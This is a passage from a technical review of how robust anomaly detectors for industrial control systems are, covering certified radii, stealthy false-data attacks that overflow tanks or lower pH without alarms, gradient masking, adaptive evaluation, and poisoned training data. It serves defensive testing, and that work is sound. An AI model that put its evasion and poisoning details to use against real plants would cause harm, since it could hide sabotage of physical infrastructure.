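Neither study provides evidence about learned detectors on plant data. Levine and Feizi tested only images, and Fawzi and colleagues' limits assume an exact linear model. Those limits are mainly useful to a builder for deciding where to place sensors. If a quantity affects only one sensor's readings, no detector can protect it against someone who controls that sensor.

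### From one window to a whole attack

The certificates so far apply to single windows, but an operator wants to know whether an attack will raise an alarm at any point. For evasion, moving from single windows to the whole attack favours the defender, because the attacker has to silence every window that would have raised an alarm. A 40-minute attack recorded once per second contains 2,351 complete windows of 50 steps. If even one of the windows that would have raised an alarm has a certified radius of 1.23, any smaller change to its 50 steps leaves at least one alarm.

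A builder who picks the largest of 2,351 estimated radii is likely to pick one that is large by chance. Dividing the permitted error of 0.1% among all the windows corrects for this and lowers the largest radius that can be certified from 1.23 to 1.09.

A long attack is no harder to hide at each time step than a short one. If 48 non-overlapping windows each have a certified radius of 1.23, hiding the attack in all of them takes a total l2 change of at least 8.5. A constant offset of about 0.17 on one channel reaches 1.23 in a single window and 8.5 over all 2,400 steps.

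In a false-alarm attack, by contrast, the attacker needs to push only one window over the threshold. The smallest certified radius among the day's windows therefore determines the protection, and the average radius that papers usually report is a poor measure of it.

In a test, the builder certifies the true window and asks what an attacker could do to it, but a live detector receives only the altered window. If the altered window raises no alarm and has a certified radius of 0.5, the true window would also have raised none, unless the attacker changed the data by at least 0.5. This helps an investigator who can bound the error in the readings another way, such as with a manual measurement.

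All of this assumes that the false readings do not affect the process. When the controller also receives them, they change what the plant does next. Suppose the controller closes the inlet valve at a level of 0.8 m. Reporting 0.799 m instead of 0.801 m is a change of less than 0.01 normalised units, but the valve stays open, and every later reading of level and flow can differ from the recorded ones. The detector then scores data from a different sequence of physical events. The certificate for the original recording does not apply to this data, which may be entirely consistent with the laws of the process.

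Timing alone can also matter. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) found that moving packets across window boundaries suppressed some detections by classifiers of industrial network traffic.

### Damage without an alarm

A certificate against evasion applies only to inputs that already raise an alarm. If an attacker plans the attack to keep the residual small from the beginning, the detector never raises one, and the only result left to certify is the absence of an alarm. Recall is also uninformative here, because it is zero by definition against an attacker who always stays below the threshold.

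*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging a detector by the damage an attacker can do without being detected. The attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and adapts whenever the defender changes them. The metric is the largest deviation this attacker can cause in a chosen physical quantity, per unit of time, without raising an alarm, plotted against the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same expected time between false alarms.

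In the earlier overflow example, the tank detector's threshold of 1 let the attacker add one unit to the error in the reported level at every step, or 100 units after 100 steps. If the detector instead uses a CUSUM score with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 3, the attacker can add 3.5 units at the first step and 0.5 at each later step, or 53 units after 100 steps. The CUSUM score roughly halves the long-run error here, although a fair comparison would first set both tests to the same interval between false alarms.

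Urbina and colleagues made that comparison on a six-stage water treatment testbed. The controller fills a tank from 0.5 m to 0.8 m, the range used in the first table, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one. If the reported level is 0.3 m too low when it reaches 0.8 m, the tank overflows. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. With single-step residuals, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and these caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented an overflow.

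That interval still means eight or nine false alarms a day. This estimate is rough because it is based on about three false alarms in an eight-hour attack-free recording.

How long an attack takes to cause damage also depends on the model used to compute the residual. In another stage, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, where it damages filtration membranes. This took more than five minutes against a nonlinear model of order 100 (roughly, one that uses 100 past values), but less than three against a nonlinear model of order 50 or a linear model of order 20. No model prevented the damage indefinitely. A builder can compare these times with how long operators need to notice a problem by other means, such as a manual test.

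A larger certified radius does not imply less physical damage. Adversarial training with a large perturbation limit could teach the tank detector to ignore its flow meter, which leaves a residual of a − b. Compare the two versions on a sudden level jump of 4 with no inflow, and on an attack in which 2 units flow in per step and the attacker controls only the level sensor:

| | Uses the flow meter | Ignores the flow meter |
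|---|---|---|
| Certified margin of the alarm for the jump | 1.73 | 2.12 |
| Changes in reported level that raise no alarm | +1 to +3 per step | −1 to +1 per step |
| Largest undetected error in level | 1 per step | 3 per step |

The second detector has the larger certified radius but allows three times the damage, so someone who compared the two by radius alone would choose the wrong one.

A certified radius is proven, but it is in normalised data units and applies to a recorded anomaly. Urbina and colleagues' measure is in metres or pH per minute and applies to attacks designed for the detector. Its reliability depends on how well the search finds the worst attack. That search is simple for a one-channel residual with a known forecast and hard for a deep network over 82 channels.

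Even a better statistical test will miss a sufficiently small falsification when there is noise, because the falsification looks like the noise. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, describe a detector for linear systems that checks whether each state lies near a weighted mean of the preceding ones. The detector needs no model of the attack, but they prove a low rate of missed detections only for attacks above a certain minimum energy.

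### A guarantee on the state of the plant

If some attacks will always go undetected, a designer can try to guarantee that they cannot move the plant far. Whether a limit exists depends on the process. Suppose an undetected attack can add at most 1 unit of excess water per step. In a tank that keeps all of its water, the excess can grow without limit. If a tenth of any excess drains away at each step, the excess can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 units. The reachable set, meaning all the states the plant can get into, is therefore bounded only in the second tank.

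In *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Feng, Lan and Shang (2025) design a detector by making this set as small as possible. They assume a known linear plant with a feedback controller. A residual vector r combines the last few steps of sensor readings and control signals, and the detector raises an alarm when ‖Pr‖² exceeds 1. The designer chooses the matrix P, which sets the weight of each direction of the residual.

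The difficulty is that nobody knows the exact distribution of the disturbances. Feng and colleagues take a sample of recorded disturbances and consider every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of it. This distance is the least average amount by which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The design, which they call distributionally robust, must satisfy three conditions:

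- The false-alarm rate is at most α for every distribution in this set.
- A region of disturbances has a probability of at least β under every distribution in the set.
- An ellipsoid contains, in the long run, every deviation of the plant's state that undetected attacks and disturbances from that region can cause together.

An algorithm then searches for the P that gives the ellipsoid the smallest volume. The attacker in the analysis has full knowledge of the system and can cancel the effect of the disturbances on the residual.

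If the ellipsoid stays clear of the overflow level, a plant engineer knows that the attacks it covers cannot cause an overflow, whether or not anyone notices them. The engineer can also see the drawback of reducing false alarms, because lowering α generally makes the ellipsoid larger.

The case study is a simulation of three connected tanks with two pumps, sampled every five seconds. The disturbances follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal one. Feng and colleagues used 200 disturbance samples for the design and compared the result with a standard likelihood-ratio detector that assumes normal disturbances. The false-alarm rates over 200,000 time points were:

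| Permitted rate α | Robust design | Likelihood-ratio detector |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.26% | 9.02% |
| 5% | 4.85% | 13.32% |
| 10% | 7.06% | 18.35% |
| 20% | 16.57% | 26.27% |

The robust design met its false-alarm guarantee at every setting, but even its lowest rate amounts to more than 200 alarms a day at this sampling interval. The comparison covers only false alarms. Feng and colleagues show how the ellipsoid changes with α and β, but they do not compare its size with that of the ellipsoid the other detector would allow, so the study does not establish that the robust design reduces damage.

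Two assumptions limit the guarantee more than the summary of the method suggests. The first concerns β, which was 0.8 in the table and applies to each block of four time steps. If the region held exactly 80% of the blocks, and the blocks were independent, the chance that ten in a row all stayed inside it would be 11%. A β close to 1 would make the guarantee more dependable and the ellipsoid larger.

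The second assumption excludes the worst attacks, in which false sensor readings and false pump commands cancel exactly and leave no trace in the residual. For example, the attacker can run a pump and subtract its effect from the reported levels. Feng and colleagues set these "strictly stealthy" attacks to zero and leave them to future work. In the three-tank study, the attacker can alter three sensors and two pumps over four steps, which makes 20 values, while the residual has only nine components. At least 11 of the 20 independent directions of attack are therefore invisible to the detector and outside the guarantee. To cover these attacks, the designer would have to protect some of the sensors or pump signals so that the attacker can no longer make the two agree.

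A learned detector makes the possible damage harder to bound. The ellipsoid exists because the residual depends linearly on the attack, which gives the set of undetected attacks a simple shape. For an autoencoder, nobody can describe that set exactly. A simulator can search it for damaging attacks, but the worst damage it finds is only a lower bound on the possible damage. A guarantee requires an upper bound, and the easiest way to get one is to run a simple model-based residual test alongside the learned detector. An undetected attack must then pass both tests, so the bound for the simple test also holds for the pair.

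## Testing a defended detector against an attacker who knows the defence

A robustness certificate covers only perturbations within its radius, and adversarial training provides no certificate. Any other claim that a defended detector is robust is based on attacks that failed, and the people who built the defence usually ran those attacks themselves.

The tank detector shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose its builder rounds the residual to the nearest whole number before computing the score. The score's slope is then zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack leaves the anomalous window unchanged, and the builder reports that no attack succeeded. But rounding has made the detector easier to evade. A residual just below 1.5 now rounds to 1 and raises no alarm, so the attacker has to reduce the residual by only 2.5 instead of 3, and the l2 size of the smallest evading change falls from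 1.73 to 1.44. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find this change at once by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent.

### The record on image classifiers

Defences that work mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker were once common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven were of this kind. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence had set on the attacker.

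Few researchers re-examine earlier defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) puts the ratio at one paper that does so for every ten that propose new defences.

Testing against adaptive attackers then became normal practice, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen published defences they chose, although nearly all had come with an adaptive test. Developers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so running a standard tool is not enough.

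Some recent work on anomaly detectors still uses only fixed attacks. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two add-on detectors that recognise network traffic altered to evade an autoencoder. Both reached an F1 of at least 0.99. But the attack took a single gradient step, changed only packet arrival times, and was not adapted to the add-on detectors, which look for changes in those times. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields might evade both, and leave adaptive attacks to future work.

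Their study also shows why a tester should confirm that an attack still works when they measure the defence. Saving the altered traffic to a file rounded the arrival times, and the traffic's reconstruction error returned almost to its original value. They tested one of the add-on detectors on these files, so the autoencoder would probably have caught much of the traffic that this detector recognised.

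### Signs of gradient masking

Rounding is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the harmful inputs. Random noise can also mask gradients, and so can a long chain of repeated computations in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Even a detector whose every step is differentiable can mask its gradients, if an attack that follows them gets stuck before finding a harmful input.

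Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the detector's output, succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds evading changes where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

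In each case, an attacker with more options does no better than one with fewer, or even does worse. For example, a white-box attacker could always copy the black-box attacker's change, so a lower white-box success rate means that the white-box search is missing changes that work.

An attack with no limit on the size of its changes must reach 100% success if the attacker can write any value to every channel, because the attacker can then replace the whole window with a normal one. An attacker who controls only the tank's flow meter, and must keep its readings within their normal range, may be unable to evade the detector at all. The tester should therefore lift the restrictions on channels and values for this check and restore them for the actual test.

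A simple programming error can look like robustness too. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that an attack on one of the thirteen defences succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss function and over 32% with another, although the two usually differ by a few points at most. The attack code used the raw gradient, which was sometimes close to zero, where the standard attack uses only the gradient's sign. Running the same attack code on the undefended detector, where it should succeed easily, can expose many such errors.

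### Adversarial training

A detector that resists the attack it trained on may have learned to mask the gradients that attack uses. The tester should therefore run the attack for more steps than training used, and keep doubling the number until the success rate stops rising. The attack should also start from several random points near the original window, because a search from a single point can get stuck. Carlini and colleagues recommend about ten starting points and at least one attack that uses no gradients.

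The test should include attacks whose size is limited by a different measure from the one used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on l-infinity changes alone gives only limited robustness under other measures. This matters especially in plants, where training with changes of up to 0.1 on every channel gives little evidence of how the detector will handle an attacker who moves four sensors across their full range.

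Adversarial training has done better in such tests than most defences. The version by Madry and colleagues was one of two defences in the 2018 study that did not rely on making gradients useless to the attacker. It classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, and the results were consistent with its developers' claims.

### Smoothing and other random defences

With a smoothed detector, the gradient from one noisy copy can point the wrong way. For example, when the tank detector adds noise of 2 to each channel of a window whose residual is 1.5, the residual becomes negative on about a third of the copies. Following the gradient from one of those copies would raise the window's residual instead of lowering it. If the attacker averages the gradients of 40 copies, the direction is wrong only about 1% of the time.

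Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect of averaging the gradient over a defence's random choices. The defence hides random pixels of an image and reconstructs them before classification. Accuracy was 35% under an attack that ignored the randomness and 15% under one that averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at each step. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training without the random step kept it above 40%. Adding the random step therefore made the adversarially trained model easier to attack, probably because the attack used during training was too weak.

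Carlini and colleagues suggest checking the attack itself by drawing the noise once, keeping it fixed, and attacking that version of the detector. If the attack still fails, it is faulty, because randomness cannot explain the failure. Fixed noise is suitable only for this check. A deployed detector that reuses one stored set of noise to save time no longer meets the proof's assumption, and an attacker who obtains that set can tailor the attack to it.

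Attacks are worth testing both inside and outside the certified radius. If one succeeds inside the radius, the implementation is probably wrong, since sampling error should account for only a tiny share of such cases. Outside the radius, only attacks can show how quickly detection falls as the alteration grows. With noise of 0.5 and 1,000 copies, the tank's alarm is certified up to 1.23 and disappears at 1.73, so a test that stops at 1.23 would miss the evasion. The tester should score the final altered window with fresh noise, using the same number of copies and the same rule for undecided votes as in operation.

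### Denoisers and combined detectors

An attack on a detector with a denoiser has to include the denoiser. If the denoiser has no usable gradient, testers commonly run it normally but treat its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. This works if the denoiser changes the data only slightly. A denoiser trained on normal plant data may change an anomalous window a lot, so the tester may need a differentiable model that imitates the denoiser more closely.

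Combined detectors raise the question of what the attack should minimise. If any one of several detectors can raise the alarm, the right quantity is the largest excess over a threshold:

max over i of (sᵢ(x + δ) − τᵢ)

The largest excess is zero or less exactly when no detector raises an alarm. Minimising the sum of the excesses can instead lead the search to an attack that is detected. For example, excesses of −3 and +1 have a lower sum (−2) than excesses of −0.1 and −0.1 (−0.2), but only the first pair triggers an alarm.

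One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had been tested with a flawed objective of this kind. It combined a classifier with a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class, and an attacker had to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier chose. The developers' attack targeted whichever detector was easiest to fool, even if it was for a different class. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. They had expected this defence to hold, because its design was simple and its original test looked careful.

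### CITADEL: a white-box test of each component

CITADEL detects deliberate radio interference, or jamming, on factory Wi-Fi networks. It analyses how the radio channel distorts each signal rather than the values the sensors report, but its structure resembles that of many plant detectors. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested it in more detail than most developers of anomaly detectors do.

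CITADEL's first stage is a tiny neural network on each sensor node, which forwards suspicious windows to a larger computer. There, a classifier labels each window as normal traffic or one of three kinds of jamming, while a second branch checks for unfamiliar data. That branch averages three measures: the classifier's lack of confidence, the window's distance from familiar data in the classifier's internal features, and how much the classifier's output changes after an autoencoder and a diffusion model reconstruct the window. When the detector was not under attack, CITADEL caught all the known kinds of jamming and 97.1% of the unfamiliar ones, with false alarms on 0.4% of normal windows.

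The white-box attacker knew every model and took up to 200 gradient steps. After each step, the test adjusted the attacker's change to the input to keep it within physical limits on its power and on how abruptly it could vary across time and frequency. The largest change allowed was 0.10 standard deviations per entry. Bouferroum and colleagues attacked the first stage, the classifier and the autoencoder separately, and then in combinations. They also tried black-box attacks, including Magmaw, a published generator of changes to wireless signals.

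Sweeping jamming, which moves across frequencies, was the easiest of the known kinds to hide from the white-box attacks. At the largest budget the results for it were:

| Attack | Windows that evade |
|---|---|
| White-box, first stage only | at most 2.1% |
| White-box, classifier and autoencoder | 0.57% |
| White-box, both stages | 0% |
| Black-box, random search with 5,000 queries | 4.4% |
| Black-box, Magmaw | 57.9% |

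The 2.1% is an upper limit, derived from an average below 0.7% over the three known kinds of jamming.

The black-box attacks did better than the white-box ones, Magmaw by a very wide margin and the random search by a smaller one. Bouferroum and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the gradients of the two stages, which point in almost unrelated directions, so a white-box attacker cannot follow both. However, an attacker only needs to evade the first stage, as Magmaw did, because the second stage receives only the windows that the first forwards. A white-box attacker could have used the same changes as Magmaw, so the gradient search on the first stage missed most of the changes that would have worked.

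Other details suggest that the search was weak. Single-step, ten-step and 100-step attacks had the same success rates. Bouferroum and colleagues take this as evidence that the search had converged, but it could also mean that the gradient was useless after the first step. They also dismiss gradient masking because every loss is differentiable, but differentiability alone does not rule it out. The combined attack on the second stage minimised the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is not one of the three signals the alarm depends on.

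The second stage was harder to evade. The random search evaded it in fewer than 0.4% of cases once a window reached it. Magmaw's evasion rate stayed below 4.7% on known jamming but reached 18.5% on one unfamiliar kind. Bouferroum and colleagues regard this stage as the real security boundary. They argue that any jamming strong enough to disrupt the link will be forwarded to it, but their experiments do not test this claim. Forwarding every window would remove the weakness, but it would require more computation and probably cause more false alarms.

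The test also does not show whether the white-box attacks would ever reach 100%, because the budgets stop at 0.10, and no attack was transmitted over the air. In a separate experiment, an attacker who controlled the connection between the stages replayed old data and evaded the second stage in 93.7% of cases. Detectors that read their data from a SCADA system ordinarily face an attacker in this position, but Bouferroum and colleagues exclude this attacker from their main results and recommend authentication and one-time codes to stop replays.

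### Measurements that mislead

Point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any time step of it, can give a useless detector a high F1 score. SWaT's attack recording contains 54,621 attacked seconds in 36 attacks, an average of about 25 minutes per attack. A detector that raises alarms at random on 1% of all seconds will flag nearly every attack at least once. After point adjustment, its recall is close to 1, its precision is about 0.93, and its F1 is about 0.96. Without the adjustment, its F1 is 0.02.

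The adjustment also hides most of the damage that an evasion attack does to the detector's recall. If the attacker silences 1,499 of the 1,500 alarms in an attack, the adjusted recall does not change. An operator may need only one alarm per attack, but then the appropriate measure is the share of attacks that trigger at least one, reported together with the number of false alarms per day.

Choosing the threshold on the test data is just as misleading. Suppose an attacker lowers the scores of all anomalous windows from 4 to 0.9, and normal windows score at most 0.8. The operator's threshold is 1, so recall is zero. A tester who looks for the best threshold after the attack could choose 0.85 and report perfect detection. The AUC has the same defect because it covers all thresholds, so it would still be 100% here even though the operator's detector misses every anomaly.

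Certified accuracy is the share of windows that a detector classifies correctly and that no change within the radius can make it misclassify. It depends mostly on normal windows. On SWaT's attack recording, a detector that never raises an alarm has a certified accuracy of 88% at every radius, because no change can alter its decisions, but its certified recall is zero. Radii for normal windows alone, as in Wang and colleagues' tests of Kitsune, also do not measure resistance to evasion.

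Averages over attacks and conditions can also hide a failure. If two attacks each evade detection on a different half of the windows, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each window succeeds on all of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a window as robust only if every attack on it fails. In CITADEL's comparison with other detectors, Magmaw's average at a budget of 0.05 is 4.2%, but its figure for sweeping jamming is 16.3%.

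### Contaminated training and calibration data

All these tests assume that the detector learned from clean data. Attack records can end up among the "normal" ones through a missing label, a badly aligned export or a compromised historian. Ozbek and colleagues measured the effect on eleven detectors with SWaT. They added attack rows equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data and kept the threshold-selection and test data clean. They chose the attack rows either at random or by how close they were to the average normal reading. In a separate condition, they added noise to some of the normal rows instead.

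| Detector | Basis of the score | F1, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30 steps | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around the nearest 20 training points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one step | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
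| Principal component analysis | Distance from the main directions of the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a point by random cuts | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Random attack rows amounting to 1% reduced the local outlier factor's score from 0.876 to 0.398 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. Noise on normal rows had little effect at the one strength tested.

Much of the difference comes from how each detector computes its scores. Five well-placed attack rows in the training data make a similar attack look normal to the nearest-neighbour detector, whereas attack rows making up 1% of the data barely change the main directions of variation in the whole dataset. Stability alone is not a reason to choose a detector, though, because the isolation forest is stable but misses 42% of attacked rows even with clean training data.

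The experiment probably overstates the harm to detectors that rely on nearby points. For all but the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random by row, so the added rows came from the same attacks as the test rows. They did not test how well contamination with one attack hides a different one. In another respect, the experiment understates the harm, because they set the thresholds using clean, labelled data, which allowed each contaminated detector to adjust.

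Contaminated calibration data can weaken a detector without affecting its model. The conformal threshold from the first section is the 990th smallest of 999 calibration window scores. If ten of those windows are attacks that score higher than every normal window, the threshold becomes the lowest of the ten attack scores, and later attacks that score no higher than that raise no alarm. The problem does not show up in normal operation, because the false-alarm rate stays below the guaranteed 1%. Certificates do not reveal it either, since they take the model and the threshold as given.

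An attacker can try to gradually poison a detector that retrains on recent plant data. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) gave the attacker full knowledge of an autoencoder and its training schedule, but only data that had raised no alarm could enter the next training set. The detector resisted this poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. As in their earlier study, the attacker had to send the same false readings to the controller and the detector. Screening new training data with the old detector is a sensible precaution, but it won't remove attacks that the old detector misses.

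### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

- Which channels can the attacker change, by how much, and does the controller receive the same false readings?
- Did the attack target the final alarm decision, including any noise, denoiser and additional detectors?
- Does the same attack code evade the undefended detector?
- Does success rise with the budget and reach 100% when the tester lifts all restrictions?
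- Did more steps, new starting points or a search without gradients find evading changes that the main attack missed?
- Did the developers fix the threshold before seeing the test data, and how many false alarms a day does it cause?
- Are the results free of point adjustment, and do they show the worst attack for each window?
- Does a certified result cover anomalous windows, and does it state the measure of size, the scaling, the number of noisy copies and the confidence level?
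- Who could have written to the training and calibration data?
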